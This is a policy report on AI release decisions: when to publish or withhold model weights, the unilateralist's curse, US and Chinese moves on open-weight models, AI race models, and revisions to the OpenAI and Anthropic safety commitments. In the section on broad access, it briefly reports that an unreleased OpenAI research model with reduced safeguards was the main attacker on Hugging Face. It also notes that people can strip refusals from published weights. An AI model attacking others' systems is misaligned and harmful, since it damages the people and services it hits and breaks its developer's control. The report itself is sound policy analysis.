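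His first proposition concerns how much use each group gets out of a substitute over time. If people value access less the later it comes, at a discount rate ρ, the expected value of a group's access is:

*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

The value of access to a substitute rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds one, so withholding a model gives attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. With a discount rate of 0.35, access is worth 2.09 to attackers and 1.90 to defenders.

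The second proposition concerns what publishing the model would add by a given date. Someone who would have found a substitute by then gains nothing, so the expected gain after *t* years is:

gain = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With the same rates and equal usefulness, release would add 50% of the model's full value to defenders after one year and 39% to sophisticated attackers. People with no other way to get such a model would gain the most. They include small defenders, but also amateur criminals, who would receive almost the full benefit.

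Neither proposition shows that a developer should publish. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release can help attackers more than defenders even when attackers would find substitutes faster. Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, and permanent control in 18%. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when he widened or narrowed the range of assumptions.

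The model also gives the chance that a defender puts protection in place before an attacker finds a substitute. If the developer never publishes, that chance is *a* / (*a* + *d*), where *a* and *d* are the average number of months that attackers and defenders need. It is 64% if attackers need seven months and defenders need four. If defenders need ten months instead, it falls to 41%, and extending their exclusive access cannot raise it above that.

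Real values for these rates do not exist yet. The lags that AISI and Epoch AI measure run from one release date to another, while Commey needs the time until a particular group can use a model, which may be much shorter for a thief and longer for a hospital. He recommends that anyone reviewing a release estimate, for each group it affects:

- how long the group would take to get an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the model
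- how much capability publication would add over a stated period
- how many people could misuse the model only because it was public

When chosen defenders get a period of early access, the reviewer should also estimate how many of the exposed systems those defenders cover and how quickly they can protect those systems. Commey would make the end of that period depend on results, such as tested patches and protected systems, and would reopen the decision if a comparable foreign model appeared or the promised repairs were not made. Anthropic's May figures for Project Glasswing included the number of flaws that maintainers had patched, but not the number of systems with those patches installed.

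## Open release of model weights and attempts to limit it

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, after months of argument over whether governments should limit such releases. US officials had discussed barring Chinese open-weight models that summer, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter defending open release, and the Chinese government had drafted export rules for its developers' strongest models.

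### What changes when a developer publishes weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies or monitor what people do with them, and anyone can remove the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards by accident, and that standard tests can miss the damage. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence forbade military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

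A model can also become more dangerous after its developer tests it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that someone could fine-tune it on virology papers, or that new techniques could make the same weights more capable. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to test the most dangerous version others could make. OpenAI tried to do this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, by testing them after harmful fine-tuning.

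The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score. OpenAI released gpt-oss despite concluding that doing so could add new biological risks. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had scored about as well, so the release may have added little to what people could already download.

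Removable safeguards still have some value. A skilled attacker can strip them out, but a casual one may not know how or may not bother. In Commey's model, they are worth including if the misuse they deter would do more harm than the legitimate work they obstruct would do good. Casual attackers also need suitable hardware, and the requirements vary widely between models. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, while Kimi K3 needs dozens of data-centre chips.

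### Why developers publish anyway

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have come mainly from China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are the best-known developers. In the United States, Meta and OpenAI have published weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observed in August that American companies were keeping even their older models closed. Europe's leading open-weight developer is Mistral, in France.

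Open release wins users quickly. According to ChinaTalk (2026), Chinese companies gained trust by publishing their weights and designs, and gave up revenue to do so. Chinese start-ups learned from DeepSeek's success that a good open model also attracts investors and talented staff. Alibaba can hope that developers who build on its free Qwen models will pay for its cloud services.

Publishing a model's weights also suits a company that is short of chips. Webster points out that Chinese developers struggle to serve users and train new models at the same time. Once the weights are public, customers and hosting companies can run the model on their own chips. American export controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that now worry some American officials.

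Publishing a model also makes it cheaper for other developers to catch up, because they can start from it instead of training their own. A leader that sells access to its best model therefore has good reason not to publish it. A follower has less to lose by publishing, and cheap open models pressure the leader to lower its prices. Commey notes that a developer can publish more than is good for society when it collects these benefits and other people suffer the harm from misuse.

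The American and Chinese governments have both encouraged open release. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models, and a Chinese plan the same year called for cross-border open-source communities. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster took this to mean that China's leaders had not settled how to balance openness with security and control. They could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they evidently thought the risks acceptable at the time.

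### The unilateralist's curse

If several developers are able to publish a dangerous model, it becomes public as soon as one of them does so. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies this problem in general terms. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not.

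In their model, *N* well-meaning agents each estimate the value of an action, such as publishing a model, and act if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the action is really harmful, each agent has some chance *p* of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one acts is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten developers and a 10% chance of error each, the probability *P* that at least one errs is 65%. With twenty developers it is 88%. The most optimistic developer makes the decision for everyone, and that developer is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and even if the average estimate is accurate.

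The 65% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but developers run similar tests, read the same research and watch what their competitors publish. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the figure would be 10%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 38%. Common tests reduce the risk that at least one developer misjudges a model, but if those tests miss a danger, many developers could publish.

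Differences between developers further raise the chance that at least one will publish. Suppose one of the ten developers is certain to publish and the other nine never would. The average chance is still 10%, but somebody is now sure to publish. The real industry is closer to this than to ten equally cautious developers, since Anthropic sells only closed models and DeepSeek regularly publishes its best. Developers also have commercial motives, which Bostrom and colleagues left out of their model, so one might publish even if it judged the danger correctly.

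Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence, or defer to a vote or another group decision. Biologists did this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that an agent who can't consult the others imagine being the most optimistic of them and ask whether the action still looks worthwhile. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people often overlook how much this kind of correction helps.

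National laws can restrain developers in one country, but the most permissive country then decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues make this point about international problems in general, and it applies to open weights because a model published in one country is soon available everywhere.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would probably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures. The case for caution is stronger for releasing weights than for many other decisions, because a developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later.

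### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration was showing signs it might ban the most advanced Chinese models. American companies were increasingly using these models because they were cheaper than domestic ones and almost as good.

American officials had several ways to restrict Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A milder option was an official advisory against using the models.

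On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others published a letter supporting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argued that open models strengthen competition, let customers control their own data and help defenders match attackers who use AI. They acknowledged that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposed prohibition. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend.

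Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) linked the companies' positions to how they make money. Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for chips, while plentiful open models could reduce the profits of Anthropic and OpenAI as both prepare to sell shares. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. He thought it was mostly about money and market power.

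Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that it would not stop China from secretly training a model for its army, and he considered such a model potentially more dangerous than any China published.

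Amodei wanted tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, and would have to be global to work. He thought China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, because it shares that interest.

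Open models could still find it harder to pass the same tests. Fable 5 passed Anthropic's own review partly because of classifiers that run on the company's servers. An open model would have to pass without them and, if the tests were realistic, after hostile fine-tuning. Above some level of capability, a common standard might stop developers from publishing weights while still allowing them to sell access. That may be justified, but supporters of open release have reason to ask where Amodei would set the level. Zhang also quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

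*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying more on procurement bans and technical defences. The case for restricting business use rests on concerns about reliance as well as misuse. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 29 July about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. A ban could reduce that reliance, but it would raise those companies' costs and leave copies of the models in use everywhere else.

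### Whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers

The July letter argued that when many people can examine a model, they find more flaws and build better safeguards. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. Who is right probably depends on how quickly people can turn a model's help into protection, and that speed differs a great deal between software and biology.

The strongest example in favor of openness in software is the attack on Hugging Face, whose staff used an open-weight model to respond after closed models refused to help. OpenAI later identified the main attacker as one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. A rule against open weights would not have prevented the attack and could have made the response harder.

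Attackers use open models too. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg. Because attackers need only one flaw that works, defenders have to cover them all. They also have to check an AI system's suggestions before using them on important machines. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts tended to expect attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term.

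Commey's model gives a rough condition for when releasing an AI system's weights helps defenders more than attackers. With his illustrative rates, defenders gain more capability over one year than sophisticated attackers do if the released system is at least 78% as useful for defence as for attack. The calculation leaves out amateur attackers and the time that patching takes.

Broad access is therefore most useful to software defenders who have the staff to act on what a model finds. Cloudflare and Mozilla have such staff, but many volunteer maintainers fell behind during Project Glasswing. Software defenders do have one great advantage, because once someone has written a patch, millions of computers can install it.

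Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares the defensive effort with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. A contagious virus spreads by copying itself, without the trials, factories and willing recipients that a vaccine needs.

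This argument rests on how biology works, and nobody has measured how much a downloadable model would help a real attacker. A model's answers to questions about laboratory work do not show that a novice could do the work. But a mistake could kill far more people than a software attack usually does, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that publishing a model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible.

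Restriction also hinders defenders less in biology than in software. Almost anyone who runs a computer may need to defend it, so no list of approved software defenders can be complete. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories are fewer and easier to identify. An AI developer could give them access to a model's biological abilities without releasing those abilities to everyone, although researchers in poorer countries might still struggle to get approval.

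### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*). The proposed bans cover models trained on what China calls "core data" and tools for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems.

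Licences would cover the core technology of the strongest large models, including weights, unpublished source code and design details, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model would be covered if it met any one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Models above it in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | No released Chinese model; the largest runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ | Better methods produce stronger models with less compute |
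| Two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 | Developers can choose a smaller design |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | The draft does not name a ranking body |

The compute figure matches the thresholds set by California and the American AI Diffusion Rule. It had no immediate effect in China, where developers have fewer chips. ChinaTalk argues that the parameter count is a better guide to the strongest Chinese models, because they tend to be very large but use only a small part of their network for each token. The top-ten test is the broadest. It covers measures including performance, use, safety and training efficiency, so a model might qualify through one narrow ranking.

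A model trained on "important data" would also need a licence, whatever its size. China's internet regulator defines such data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Exceptions include models for which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developer meets several other conditions.

The exemptions leave Chinese companies considerable room to keep serving foreign users. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the controls would not apply to a model that foreign customers use through an app, website or API. They also would not apply to technology that is already public. Foreigners could therefore keep using Kimi K3's published weights, and Moonshot could keep selling access to the model. But Moonshot would need a licence to send the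 unpublished weights of a similar successor to a foreign partner.

New open releases would get a simpler procedure. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that automatic licensing would allow exports involving open-source development to go ahead once the company had registered. If the ministry applies the rule this way, it will mainly get advance notice of releases and a legal basis for stopping some of them later. ChinaTalk also noted that companies have an incentive to release weights before the rule takes effect, because those weights will be exempt.

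Temporary registration began on the day of the announcement. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners or let a foreign owner take control of it. This applies even to deals already in progress. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release.

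So far, registration has not prevented open release. In late October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open release and overseas licensing (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). Neither company had confirmed this. Moonshot then published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about three weeks after registration began.

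Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the bans and licences as proposals and warned companies not to rely on the planned exemptions before the final text appears. The ministries do not seem to have published a final text by early December.

### What Chinese developers have done since

Several Chinese developers have reduced what their models can do in cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that recent models from Alibaba and Moonshot are also weaker at attack and better at defence. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in the same month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

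Alibaba went further and introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. This keeps hackers from getting the full model, fits the draft rules, which exempt hosted services, and lets Alibaba charge for access. The company had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so business reasons may have influenced the decision as much as the government's proposal did.

The timing suggests that the draft influenced developers, but the draft can't explain everything they did. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the model in August, two months before the draft appeared. Developers may also have wanted to avoid American sanctions or blame for an attack.

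In Moonshot's case, the reduction was modest. Xiaojian Li of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun told Bloomberg that removing attack material from training is a good compromise but that no method can eliminate the risk. Someone with the right data could try to teach a downloaded model what its developer left out.

### Options between closed and fully open

Özcan and colleagues propose basing how openly each model is released on its demonstrated safety. A weak model might be released to everyone, while a more capable one would be available only under certain conditions. Zhang would make the tests behind such decisions more precise by having developers specify the skills, money, organisation and time of the attacker they have in mind. A model may be safe enough to publish if the worry is a lone amateur, but not if it would give a well-funded group the one skill it lacks.

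A developer could let approved researchers download the weights, so that they could study the model's internals and adapt it, which an API usually does not allow. But each recipient would have to protect its copy as well as the developer does, since a single leak would turn limited release into open release. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone soon leaked the weights.

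Commey suggests a narrower version for emergencies, in which hospitals, power companies and other critical organisations keep a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse. Hugging Face recommended a similar backup after its own experience. Alternatively, a developer could give identified responders an isolated workspace and a mode with fewer safeguards, and log everything they do.

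Developers can also delay publication to give chosen defenders time to prepare. Commey's illustration assumes that defenders need about five months on average to prepare and attackers about 13 to get a substitute. The chance that a defender is protected before an attacker gets a substitute or the published model is then 60% with a six-month delay, 70% with a one-year delay and 72% if the developer never publishes, so most of the benefit comes in the first year. The lags that AISI measured are well under 13 months, so the real chances may be lower.

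Another option is to change what the published model knows. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did for hacking. Amodei also points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which aims to confine certain knowledge to a separable part of the model. A developer could then publish the rest and keep the dangerous part for vetted users.

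Both methods should work better for knowledge that few people need. Most users would never notice if a model lacked information about making viruses more contagious. Hacking is much harder to separate from what users need, because Mythos Preview's ability to attack software came from its skill at programming, which many customers are paying for.

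## How competition weakens developers' restraint

A developer that withholds a model, delays a training run or adds safeguards gives something up, and how much it is willing to give up depends partly on its rivals. Amodei thought that Anthropic had lost a significant part of its lead by holding Mythos back. Researchers were using game theory to study competitive pressure years before ChatGPT was released, and the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since 2018 allow a partial test of the researchers' conclusions.

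### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

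A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the second team lets it win, the second team can expect a value of *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

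*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could expect a payoff of 0.3 from letting the leader win and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so the leader would lose to a less careful team. At an enmity of 1, the second team would give up nearly all its precautions to win, so the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

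### More rivals and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap in capability between the best two. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. If nobody knows even their own capability, every team has the same 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win but also makes its victory more dangerous, and the two effects balance at *s* = 1/(*en*), again up to 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

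| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages are not forecasts, but they show a surprising pattern. In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak or in a close race has a stronger reason to cut corners. More rivals can also reduce the danger in one case, when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With capabilities ranging from 0 to 5 and an enmity of 0.5, moving from two teams to five would lower the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

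The finding on information is a problem for anyone who wants outside tests of frontier models, because developers can see from published scores how close their rivals are. But the finding may not hold for a race that lasts for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace, probably because neither can see whether the other is holding back. The firms can go on racing forever if the shared risk is low, but not if it is high enough.

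### What the model leaves out

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers release new models every few months, and several can make money at the same time, so they lose less by coming second than the teams in the model do. The modelled teams also feel equal enmity towards each other and agree on how much danger remains at a given level of safety. Real developers often disagree about that danger, and a team that underestimates it may neglect safety even without enmity. The model also leaves out governments that could punish carelessness and customers who might prefer a safer product.

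Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, changed one of its main conclusions by letting the race unfold over time. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge partly by chance, so the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or immediately deploy either a more powerful version or a safer one. A disaster harms both states.

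The state that is behind waits if the states are only moderately hostile, or if it is too weak to win even by cutting corners. The shared risk is then lower than it would be if that state caught up, as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. But a very hostile state that is only somewhat behind will gamble on a version of the system it does not understand, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In that case the shared risk falls if it catches up, so a large lead over a capable enemy can be more dangerous than an even race.

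People in a laboratory game behaved similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Players' general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the researchers accounted for their position and the earlier moves. Players still made unsafe choices when doing so put them at substantial risk. Unlike developers, they had no engineers, regulators or reputations to consider, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

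Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can backfire, because a state may then deploy a more powerful version than it otherwise would have, and the added risk can cancel or outweigh the benefit. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 shows how safeguards can lead to wider deployment. The company sold a Mythos-class model to the public only after it judged its classifiers strong enough, though this does not show that the total risk rose.

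### Why securing a lead can backfire

These models give some support to restriction. Chip controls and good security can reduce the number of developers at the frontier and widen the leader's lead, and both effects usually allow more caution. In the formula, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8.

The gain disappears if the effort to secure the lead also doubles enmity to 1, because 0.4/1 is the same 0.4 as before. Safety improves only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity does. Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China well enough to show whether it or the lead has grown faster since 2022. Stafford and colleagues would add that trying to secure the lead can turn a rival that was content to wait into one that gambles.

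*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes further harms of racing. The United States and China would find it harder to cooperate on safety research, and secrecy would hinder public debate about the risks. Officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

A lead over a distant competitor also does little for safety if another is close behind. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over the second team. If an American developer's closest rival is also American, controls that hold back Chinese developers do not widen that lead. A leader can also use its extra time to sell more or to start training its next model sooner, instead of taking precautions.

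Another way to reduce the pressure is to offer the state that is behind something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which that state agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the prize for being first is large, such a pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow. Chip controls that widen the gap could therefore help or hinder a pact, depending on how wide the gap already is.

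### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusually direct attempt to prevent a race. The company feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would leave too little time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

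In the model's terms, this was a promise to reduce enmity to zero towards a rival that shared OpenAI's aims. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival qualified and how close it was to building AGI. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, which gave it a reason to keep competing.

The principles that OpenAI published in 2026 do not mention its 2018 promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). In them, the company acknowledges that it has become a much larger force in the world. Altman has also argued for resisting the temptation of AGI's power by sharing the technology widely, so that no one holds it alone. This argument favours having several strong developers, whereas the 2018 promise would have concentrated effort in one project. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, so it is unclear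 whether the promise has lapsed.

### OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires before it deploys a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a new clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set four conditions for doing so:

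- it would first confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed
- it would announce the adjustment publicly
- it would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

The clause makes some sense, because if criminals can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, strict refusals by OpenAI may inconvenience honest users without preventing much harm. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Each could give up most of its earlier safeguards and still be slightly more protective than the worst competitor. Each might also find that its own adjustment added little to the overall risk, even if the adjustments together added a great deal.

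Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, praised the document's clearer structure but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The timing fits the theory of a race but does not show that competition caused either change.

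### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, as models became more dangerous. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

The commitment was never absolute. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. The clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

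Anthropic had also dropped a smaller promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had promised in 2023 that before it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it. It had not published those tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 rules.

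On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused and the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

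One of the demoted commitments, to protect weights from theft with security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic might reach the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or limiting deployment so severely that the effect would be similar.

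### Anthropic's other reasons for the change

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited slow government action and the difficulty of proving danger, as well as competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused on such evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

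He also denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main goal of these policies, which he helped to design in 2023. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give lawmakers tested practices to copy. He thought the old rules had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement, because the company would face enormous burdens if it declared that a model had passed a threshold, and so had an incentive to decide that the model had not.

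The new policy does contain some promises that depend on what competitors do. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard is not limited to those models.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
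| It has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or soon to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first row closely resembles *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading team takes as much care as its lead allows and no more. The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the most dangerous situation in the model, and the one Anthropic said looked likely enough to prepare for.

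### What the critics replied

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made later agreements harder, both between developers and with governments. A developer that holds back because it expects a rival to do the same needs some reason to believe the rival. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though the policy had always allowed revisions.

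Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but later took a more favourable view. They thought Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause, or drop the pledge openly, which they preferred. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it considers its models' risks justified. But they pointed out that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report finding unacceptable risk would attract much less attention if the company carried on anyway. They added that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

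Chris Painter, the director of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, liked the emphasis on public reporting. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment triggers a response.

These documents give clearer evidence of weaker promises than of weaker safeguards. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause. Both companies have since delayed work on models despite strong competition. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it delayed a training run by six weeks amid wider calls for the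 industry to slow down.

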